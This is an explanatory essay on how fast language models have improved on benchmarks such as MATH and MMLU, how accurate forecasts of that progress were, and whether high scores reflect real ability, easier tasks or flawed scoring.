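# Language-model progress on benchmarks: how fast it has been and how much thinking the tasks require

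## What a surprising test score can and cannot show

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting its internal connections trillions of times to make the word that actually came next more likely. Models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude can answer questions, write software and solve mathematics problems. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores have repeatedly risen years earlier than experts expected. For example, on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, models in 2022 scored far above forecasts made the year before.

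Much of the later progress came from letting models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers make a reasoning model by training a language model further to write long chains of thought. They use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for attempts that succeed.

A surprisingly high test score has three possible explanations. On the real-ability explanation, the score rose because the model acquired the ability that the test's makers wanted to measure. This depends on the assumption that if people have to think hard to do a task, a machine must too. That assumption may be wrong, and on the easier-task explanation, the task takes less thinking than experts assumed because, for example, broad knowledge or familiar methods are enough. On the faulty-score explanation, the model may not really have done the task, and the score is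 misleading because the answers had leaked, the questions contained errors, a guess was often enough, or the developers had tuned the system to that one test.

A surprising score can have several explanations at once. Suppose a model's score on a hundred physics questions rises from 30 to 80. Of the fifty additional questions it answered correctly, it may have seen ten during training, solved twenty-five with a textbook method that the question writers thought obscure, and worked out the other fifteen by reasoning that its predecessor could not do. The disagreement is then about how much of the gain each explanation accounts for, which the total score does not show.

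### Chess

Chess is an old example of the inference going wrong. It is an unusually clear one because engineers designed the winning program by hand and knew how it chose its moves.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that there would be no chess programs that could beat everyone. Any program that did so would be one "of general intelligence", he thought, as temperamental as a person, and it might turn down a game because chess bored it and it preferred to talk about poetry. He based this guess on an argument from the psychologist Eliot Hearst, who held that a program without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts would never reach the level of the best humans. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* reproduces Hofstadter's prediction, from page 678 of the book.

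Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and a Nobel laureate in economics, erred in the other direction. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was far too early, and he helped design a program that tried to imitate a grandmaster's thinking. He told the New York Times in February 1996, in a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, that he had not understood how much brute force would contribute. Both Simon and the man whose prediction was in effect "never" had assumed that a champion program would have to think somewhat as a grandmaster does.

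IBM's Deep Blue chose its moves by searching. For each legal move, it considered the opponent's replies, its own answers, and so on for six or more steps. It then used a formula to score the positions at the ends of these lines and played the move that led to the best score. Accounts of its speed differ. *An Architect of A.I* (The Dish, 2013), quoting a profile of Hofstadter, gives a speed of up to 330 million positions a second, while a Washington Examiner article gives 200 million, or 36 billion in the three minutes a player has on average for a move. In February 1996 Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2 (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). It won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½ (Friedel, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, 2026).

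Deep Blue could do nothing but choose chess moves. Davis pointed out that it could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Even before the rematch, Hofstadter told the Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. This is the easier-task explanation, and it is hard to dispute for Deep Blue.

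In 2023 Hofstadter met a similar surprise and drew a different lesson. He had earlier criticised the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 energetically, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) notes. In Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, which appeared that June, he went through the goals that had toppled (Kasparov's defeat, then Go, translation, answers to difficult questions, even poetry) and described the experience as the collapse of some of his core beliefs. He had expected anything remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years. What surprised him completely was that the models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction only, and he would never have thought that depth could come out of such a design. (The description fits the production of a single word. The model then reads back what it has written,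 so a long chain of thought does give it a kind of loop.)

In 1996, then, he had lowered his opinion of chess. In 2023 he did not lower his opinion of language. He said instead that he had to start crediting the models with meaning, ideas and some degree of thinking, and that the human mind was perhaps less complex than he had imagined. Performance alone could not settle which belief he ought to revise. For Deep Blue he had a description of the search procedure and could check that it left the deep thinking out. Nobody had a comparable description of how ChatGPT arrived at a given answer, and Hofstadter's change of mind does not supply one, though it is good evidence of how badly a thoughtful expert had misjudged the pace. He was also still noticing blunders, among them a ChatGPT "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd. (Take n = 1.)

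### Three senses of depth

Simon and the philosopher John Searle agreed on how Deep Blue worked but disagreed on whether to call what it did thinking. Simon was willing to because Deep Blue combined brute force with an ability to recognise and discard useless moves. Searle said "baloney" and compared it to a pocket calculator. It helps to ask instead about depth of cognition, meaning how much thinking a task requires, and to distinguish three senses of the term.

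Tasks differ in how many dependent steps they require, where each step needs the result of an earlier one. Multiplying 3,523 by 5,573 on paper takes no cleverness, but the carries pass from column to column, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. In *Process vs. Product* (2023), Steve Newman, who co-founded the startup that became Google Docs, reported that he gave GPT-4 this problem ten times and got ten wrong answers.

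Another kind of depth is the need for an idea that the solver does not already have. An example is the puzzle of trying to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners are removed, leaving 62 squares. Trial and error won't settle whether this can be done, but the colours of the squares will. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. The proof takes two lines once the solver thinks of the colours, and someone who has seen the puzzle before needs no new idea. Depth in this sense therefore depends on what the solver has read, which matters a good deal for language models because they are trained on much of the internet.

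The last is the ability to cope when the task changes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the story is changed to say outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, the question becomes trivial, but a solver who has memorised the riddle may still answer "his mother". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list this kind of failure among the weaknesses of 2025 models in *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

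The claim that chess turned out to be shallow is right about the new ideas and adaptability it required, but wrong about the number of steps. Deep Blue considered billions of positions for a move. It needed no new ideas during a game, and it could not adapt to a change in the rules. If the organisers had altered how the knight moves, its engineers would have had to modify it.

### Shallow tasks and shallow machines

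Newman applies the chess lesson to language models. In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), he wrote that five years earlier almost anyone would have said that a top mark in the Advanced Placement biology exam, a university-level test for American school pupils, took substantial reasoning. GPT-4's result suggested to him that a top mark could also come from "shallow reasoning in conjunction with a ridiculously large base of knowledge". In *Process vs. Product*, he argued more generally that the models' success at many different tasks revealed "as much about the shallowness of those tasks" as about any depth in the models.

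His explanation was that training text consists mostly of finished products. It includes the published novel but none of the drafts, and working code without the debugging. He therefore expected models to do well on tasks that need only a single pass and badly on those that require trying something, noticing a problem and going back. The tasks AI was starting to handle at the time seemed to fit this pattern. A new employee could have done them in the first five minutes on the job, with no background on the company, and they could be broken into pieces that a qualified person could finish in a few minutes without backtracking.

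In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, written in February 2025 after reasoning models had arrived, Newman (2025) said that more and more tasks were starting to "look like chess". He thought the models were not obviously better than people at judgement, but made up for it by working through thousands of reasoning steps and memorising vast numbers of facts and patterns. He left open whether their judgement was also improving, and wished for more information on how OpenAI's newest models had achieved their scores.

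Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "shallowness" to describe the machines, whereas Newman's claim is mainly about tasks. Their evidence is a set of failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in repetitive loops in a simple Pokémon game. Models misread analog clocks and calendars in problems that most ten-year-olds can manage. KataGo, a program that ranked among the best Go players in the world in 2022, lost to a predictable series of moves that led it into blunders no amateur would make. Two years later, engineers still could not make it robust against such attacks. The KataGo case is the most telling because one system showed both top-level performance and a gross failure to adapt at the same game. These failures cannot show that the machines' successes were shallow too, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that they do. They grant that models of the same period reached gold-medal level at the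 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they say it is unclear how long the shallowness will last.

### Making the claim testable

A longstanding objection to calling tasks shallow is that people do it after a machine has succeeded at them. The AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted his error and noted how many people were rushing to say that the machine was not actually intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Newman's defence is that people learn how a problem differs from general intelligence only by solving it. That may well be how it has happened historically. But if a machine's success is the only evidence that a task was shallow, every success confirms the claim and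 no result could count against it.

One remedy is to commit to predictions in advance, as Newman partly did in 2023 when he described which tasks models would handle and listed developments that could prove him wrong. One was that models might become able to talk themselves step by step through a complex thought process, perhaps with the help of suitable training examples. He was "fairly skeptical" and expected that each kind of task would still need its own training. Reasoning models have since taken roughly this route, so his view has been tested, and how well it has held up depends on how they do on long and unfamiliar work.

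Evidence can also come afterwards, provided it is independent of the original score. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, disputes the *Nature* headline it takes as its title. The headline rested on benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", but a system can beat people on such a benchmark without being better than them at reading comprehension. Mitchell is questioning the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. An exam may have construct validity for people, whose marks tend to correlate with their performance elsewhere, but lack it for machines.

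Mitchell gives several reasons why a score can mislead. The model's training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Outsiders often cannot check for this because companies such as OpenAI do not publish what they train on. The model may also have trained on similar questions and reused their patterns. Or it may have found a shortcut, a cue or method that gives the right answer without the reasoning the question was written to require. One system that identified skin cancers in photographs relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

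It can be hard to tell whether a shortcut means that the task was easier than people had thought or that the score was faulty. A workable rule is to check whether the method still works outside the test. The ruler would not help with a patient who hadn't been photographed beside one, so the score was faulty. Deep Blue's search worked against the world champion in a real match, so the task was easier than people had thought.

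The three explanations also make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the questions or look elsewhere:

| Explanation | New questions of the same kind, carefully checked | Questions altered so that the familiar method fails | Other tasks that need the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ability | Score holds | Score mostly holds | Performance rises too |
| Easier task | Score holds | Score falls | Little change |
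| Faulty score | Score falls | Score falls | Little change |

Real results are seldom this clear. An altered question may be harder than the original or badly worded, in which case people would also do worse on it, so a fair comparison needs human scores on both versions. Researchers can sometimes also check the model's method by reading its chain of thought or examining the inside of the network, though a written explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. New and altered questions matter even more at saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates systems. Two models that score 98% on the same test may differ greatly in all three kinds of depth, and running that test again will not show the difference.

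## The MATH and MMLU forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how fast AI systems would improve on four benchmarks. Two of these, MATH and MMLU, test language models. Steinhardt's research group had helped build both, and meant them to be harder than the tests that models were then passing. By June 2022 the best scores on both were well above what the forecasters had thought likely.

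### The two benchmarks

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from practice exams and course materials that were free online. One asks, "How many chromosomes do all human somatic cells contain?" The answer is 46. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, which is the number of pairs. Other questions take some working out. If 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? (42 baps are 70 yaps, which are 40 daps.)

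Each MMLU question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, reported 43.9% for GPT-3 and 48.9% for UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other sets of questions. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they knew it and an educated guess where they did not. They doubted that enlarging the models would be enough, partly because people have written so little about obscure subjects, and they expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

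MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, with 5,000 reserved for testing. In one problem, Tom owns six marbles. Three are yellow and look exactly alike, and the others are red, green and blue. The model must find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, from six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. The model must give the exact final answer without any options to choose from, so guessing helps much less than on MMLU.

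*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported a best score of 6.9% among the models tested. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Extending that trend, the researchers calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms. When they had GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, write out a solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They guessed that an early mistake threw off everything after it.

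### The contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to how accurate their probabilities are. The prize pool was $5,000 for each benchmark, spread over predictions for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Participants gave a probability distribution over possible scores, so one could later check how far off their central estimate was and whether they had allowed for an error that large.

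The two other benchmarks tested computer vision. Something Something v2 is a video recognition test. The CIFAR-10 question was about robustness, meaning how well a system recognises objects in small images that someone has subtly altered to fool it. These were the central forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
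| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true score. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. The questions were not really independent, because a general advance in language models raises both MATH and MMLU scores, so the evidence of poor calibration is a bit weaker than the 5% figure implies. Robustness improved more slowly than forecast, so the forecasters did not underestimate progress in every area of AI.

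The two language scores also rose differently. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher had already passed the forecast for June 2022 by December 2021, with 60.0%, and its successor Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022. On MATH, the published record stayed at 6.9% until Google's Minerva raised it to 50.3%.

### How surprising was it?

In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) used the contest as her main example of experts underestimating language models. She also cited surveys of researchers and a later forecasting tournament. Cotra was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the contest. She wrote that superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) had "massively undershot reality". There are several reasons to be careful about her conclusion.

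The Hypermind interface capped how wide a distribution participants could enter, which may explain the miss on MMLU but explains little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own predictions, examined how much the interface had affected them. On MATH he had not reached the cap, although he would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several distributions. Even then, he thought it 90% likely that the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU he gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

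The forecasters may also not have tried very hard. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about 80 dollars per benchmark, or 20 dollars per date. But Steinhardt had separately paid about 2,500 dollars for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group he picked for its track record and interest in AI, and its members worked without Hypermind's restrictions. Their 75th percentile for MATH in 2026 was around 50.3%, so they gave about a one-in-four chance that scores would be higher than that after five years. Minerva reached that level in one year. This is probably the best evidence that the surprise was real. It is not entirely independent of Lifland's forecast, though, since Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists an "Eli", presumably Lifland, among the three members of its prize-winning team.

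The publication date is a more awkward problem. Google published the Minerva result on the day the question closed, according to Steinhardt, or one day earlier, according to Cotra. Had it come out a couple of days later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The June 2022 miss is therefore weak evidence on its own. The forecasts for later years were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. They are a better guide because a model reached roughly the 2025 level three years early, and a few days either way would not change that.

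Part of the jump also reflected what existing models could already do. When the Google team tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available model, on MATH, it scored 19.1%, but nobody had published a result like that. The forecasters were working from GPT-2 and GPT-3 scores obtained without effective use of chain of thought or repeated attempts, so they had little idea how well existing models could do with those techniques.

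Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better than the forecasters. The forecast of 52% for 2025 had startled Steinhardt, who was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. He thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. These are recollections and informal remarks, and Cotra found no other predictions that researchers had registered in advance.

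Steinhardt's forecasts a year later were much more accurate. In July 2022 he and his research group spent about an hour listing ways Minerva could improve, such as better methods of choosing among its answers, more mathematical training text and a better-trained base model. They also estimated that calculation errors made up about 30% of its remaining mistakes. He published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. His median forecasts for June 2023 were 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU. The results were 69.6% and 86.4%, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions.

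Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU, where the result was far outside their distribution. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt made his own forecast. He pointed out that a model with Minerva's skill in the sciences and Chinchilla's in everything else would already score about 74%. Two good forecasts are a small sample, but they suggest that the 2021 forecasts failed partly because forecasters didn't look closely at how models could improve, which is easier to do once somebody has shown a method that works.

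### How Minerva got its score

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva. The Google team made it by training PaLM, the company's general language model, further on mathematical text, mainly from scientific preprints and web pages containing formulas. Cleaning had often removed the formulas from earlier collections of web text, so the team wrote software that kept them.

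To get an answer, the researchers showed the model four solved problems followed by the new one. The model imitated the examples by writing a chain of thought. It had no calculator. They had the largest version attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. These were the scores on MATH for three sizes of model, where B stands for billions of parameters:

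| Size | PaLM, one attempt | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62B | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540B | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, training on mathematical text added about 25 points, and voting among the model's own answers added another 17. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM even without voting. The MATH paper was therefore right that size alone would not get far, but wrong to expect that the missing ingredients would be hard to find. More mathematical text and voting were enough to pass 40%, a score that, by the paper's calculation, would have required an impossible number of parameters.

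"Majority" voting is a slightly misleading name, because the winning answer does not need more than half of the votes. Suppose that on the marble problem a model answers 7, correctly, in 30% of its attempts. In another 10% it leaves out the pair of yellows and answers 6. In 10% it counts the yellow marbles as distinct and answers 15. The remaining 50% is split equally among five other wrong answers. In 64 attempts, the model will answer 7 about 19 times and give each wrong answer about 6 times, and the vote selects 7 about 97% of the time.

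*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a general formula. Let p₁ be the probability of the right answer on one attempt, pₖ the probability of each wrong answer, and N the number of attempts. If p₁ is larger than every pₖ, then

$$P(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - \sum_k e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

The result of voting depends on the gap between how often the model gives the right answer and how often it gives each wrong one. The formula is a cautious lower bound, so it guarantees only 77% for the marbles, but the guarantee approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one, as when a model usually leaves out the yellow pair, more attempts make the vote more certain to be wrong.

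Voting therefore removes scattered mistakes, but it cannot correct a consistent misunderstanding or make up for a missing method. It added 17 points, which suggests that Minerva had a workable method for many problems but carried it out unreliably.

### Was the score genuine?

MATH problems and their solutions are on the web, so Minerva might have memorised them. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran three checks, all on the 62B model. First, they took the 100 solved problems on which the model's attempts agreed most, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the problems. Second, they changed the wording or the numbers in twenty solved problems, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. Later researchers altered questions much more heavily. Third, they excluded attempts that closely resembled the official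 solutions and took the most common answer among the rest. The score did not drop much until they also excluded attempts that were fairly dissimilar.

These checks make it unlikely that copied solutions explain much of the score. They are weaker evidence about whether the model could solve problems that had been changed more substantially, since someone who has learned a standard method can also apply it to new numbers.

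The other worry was that the model reached some right answers by wrong reasoning, since the scoring counts only the final answer. The researchers read the 62B model's solutions to 100 random problems, twenty from each difficulty level. They estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The 30% figure comes from very few solutions, because the model got only some of those twenty problems right. If the 8% is about right, excluding those answers would lower the model's single-attempt score from 27.6% to roughly 25%. Faulty scoring therefore explains only a small part of the rise.

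### How much thinking MATH required

Cotra wrote that most college-educated adults would get "well under half" of the MATH problems right, and that Minerva did much better than the majority of humans. In a comment on her post, Matthew Barnett replied that the difficulty was somewhat exaggerated. After looking through the problems, he thought that many, perhaps most, were "simple plug-and-chug problems", in which the solver puts the given numbers into a known procedure. He suspected that the human scores of 40% to 90% had more to do with the time limit.

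The human test included only six university students, who had one hour for twenty problems, or three minutes per problem, and had to do all calculations by hand. They got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right. One of the two who got 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and lost both points through small arithmetic errors. Barnett's point about time pressure is a good one, since Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that an expert with enough time should in theory get everything right.

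The students' results don't support Cotra's statement about adults very well either, since only one of the six scored below half. It may still be true of adults who have forgotten their school algebra, but their scores would depend more on knowledge and practice than on deep thought. Her comparison with Minerva also depends on the voting, since on a single attempt the model scored 33.6%, less than the 40% (8 out of 20) scored by the student who disliked mathematics.

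Some of the problems are certainly routine. One example in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is to find the number of ways to choose n things from n things, which is 1. That problem may be an easy outlier, but Lewkowycz and colleagues illustrate their work with a level 4 problem (out of 5) of a kind found in many textbooks. The task is to find where a line crosses the y-axis, given that it is parallel to y = 4x + 6 and passes through (5, 10). The line has the form y = 4x + b, so 10 = 20 + b and b = −10.

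Other problems are less routine. In one, the solver must find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, where i is the square root of −1. The official solution completes the square, rewrites 1 + i in terms of an angle, takes a square root and then applies a trigonometric identity. Every step is standard, but the solver has to choose the steps and get each one right. Hendrycks and colleagues said that applying school methods directly would not solve most of the problems, and that people often need problem-solving heuristics. Neither they nor Barnett counted the routine problems, so claims about their proportion rest on impressions.

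Official solutions can also make a problem seem to need more steps than it does. One problem asks how many three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" are divisible by 3. The official solution works through six cases and adds them up to get 30. Despite its poor scores, GPT-2 produced a neater solution. There are 90 possibilities for the first two digits, and exactly a third of them make the number divisible by 3.

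Minerva's results fit Barnett's view fairly well as far as new ideas are concerned. Training on more mathematical text produced the largest gain, and further training on MATH's own practice problems produced no improvement. Ordinary mathematical writing seems to have already contained the methods Minerva needed. This easier-task explanation probably accounts for a large part of the result.

It does less well on the number of dependent steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that the 62B model solved and the 8B model did not. They attributed 82 of the smaller model's failures to incorrect reasoning and 70 to incorrect calculation. The larger model was better at carrying a solution through to the end, an ability that competition mathematics is supposed to measure. We can't conclude much about coping with change from twenty lightly edited problems.

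MMLU tests different abilities from MATH. GPT-3 scored 47.4% on college medicine but 29.9% on elementary mathematics, which would be odd for a human student but is natural for a system that had read a great deal and calculated badly. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Guessing also inflates the scores. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, then GPT-3, which scored 43.9% overall, knew about 25% of the answers, and Chinchilla, which scored 67.5%, knew about 57%. By that estimate, the improvement was larger than the raw scores suggest, but much of it was probably in knowledge.

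Hendrycks and colleagues looked for memorised MMLU questions by checking whether GPT-3 did better in subjects where it could more easily predict the wording of the questions, and found that it did not. They acknowledged that GPT-3 had been trained on related material, but MMLU was meant to test what models learn from such material. Their check did not cover contamination in later models.

### Saturation

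MMLU was close to saturation by 2023, when GPT-4's score came within about three points of the estimate for experts.

MATH took longer. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records the official June 2023 result as 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives 84.3% for the end of 2023, which GPT-4 also reached when it could write and run programs. The forecasting contest did not allow such help, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The forecasters of 2021 had expected 52% by 2025, but by then the best models scored above 97% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 of the problems.

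## Forecasts made since 2022 and how they scored

Forecasters misjudged MATH and MMLU in 2021, and in 2022 superforecasters, subject experts and AI researchers all underestimated how soon language models would improve. Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate on benchmarks, but most of the people who made them already expected fast progress, and their forecasts of AI companies' revenue were badly wrong.

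### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute designed the process to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

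The tournament had 172 questions. Only 38 had known answers by mid-2025, when the institute scored them for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then came about. (QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.)

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
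|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One result that had been given a 9% chance would prove little, but four unlikely results together are harder to attribute to chance. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. Like the 2021 results, they were not really independent. But all four together cannot be more likely than the least likely one, so the chance was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6% by the experts'. The calculation is rough because it treats each group as one person, and the institute had other AI questions besides these four.

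The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also underestimated the cost of green hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other questions.

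The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not occur. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

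Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They also found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks are no evidence that they are right about human extinction.

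### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who later built up the forecasting project AI Impacts, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In the summer of 2022 she put the same questions to about 740 researchers, 45 of whom had also answered in 2016.

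The writer Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged the 2016 researchers to have been about right. They had put six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result, AI's continued failure to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. They had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. Cotra, however, cited surveys of researchers as evidence that experts had underestimated language models.

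According to Alexander's table, six milestones arrived before the researchers expected, and five of those involve language or code, such as writing simple sorting programs in Python and answering open-ended factual questions. The researchers had expected all five in 2026, but Alexander dates them to 2021 or 2022. The overdue milestones included laundry, Angry Birds and the strategy game StarCraft. The researchers' record looks balanced because their late forecasts for language offset their early ones for robots and games.

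The 2022 survey did much worse. All nine milestones reached since then or earlier came sooner than the researchers predicted, eight of them outside the 90% range. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, an AI system had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected a program of that standard in 2027. The question may have confused respondents, who could reasonably assume that nobody would ask about something already achieved. But ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, for which the median predictions had been four to ten years away.

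Alexander suspects that respondents mostly chose a delay that sounded reasonable for a medium-hard problem, whatever the year. If they had done only that, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and keeping their dates fixed. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck, because the usual guess of five to ten years happened to be correct at the time.

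Other answers also suggest that the researchers had not thought much about dates. In 2016 their median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about automating every occupation. In 2022 the order in which they expected the milestones was almost uncorrelated with the order in which AI reached them. The grading is uncertain, and Alexander's tables are inconsistent on whether AI had matched people at transcribing accented speech, but grading errors are unlikely to explain nine misses in the same direction. The misses are weaker evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the progress, since few respondents seem to have tried very hard.

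### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, analysed the results. Its figures for the five benchmarks and for revenue are as follows:

| Measure | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
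| SWE-bench Verified (faults and requests in real Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B |

The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They didn't repeat the large, one-sided misses of 2022. On Cybench, many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of AI-assisted hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that developers were tuning their models for that test and that scores would soon approach the ceiling.

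The two best forecasts look slightly less impressive when examined closely. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. While people were still making forecasts for FrontierMath, OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model, so later forecasters already knew about more than half of the eventual rise.

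The respondents were also far from typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

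A group like this would predict faster progress than the superforecasters of 2022, so its accuracy does not show that experts in general have become more accurate. It also forecast only about a year ahead, whereas the tournament's participants forecast up to three. Group members who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

### Scores and effects in the world

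The largest miss in the AI Digest survey was on revenue. Part of the error came from the outdated $4.7 billion baseline, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought that total to at most $19.2 billion. It grew about 4.8-fold.

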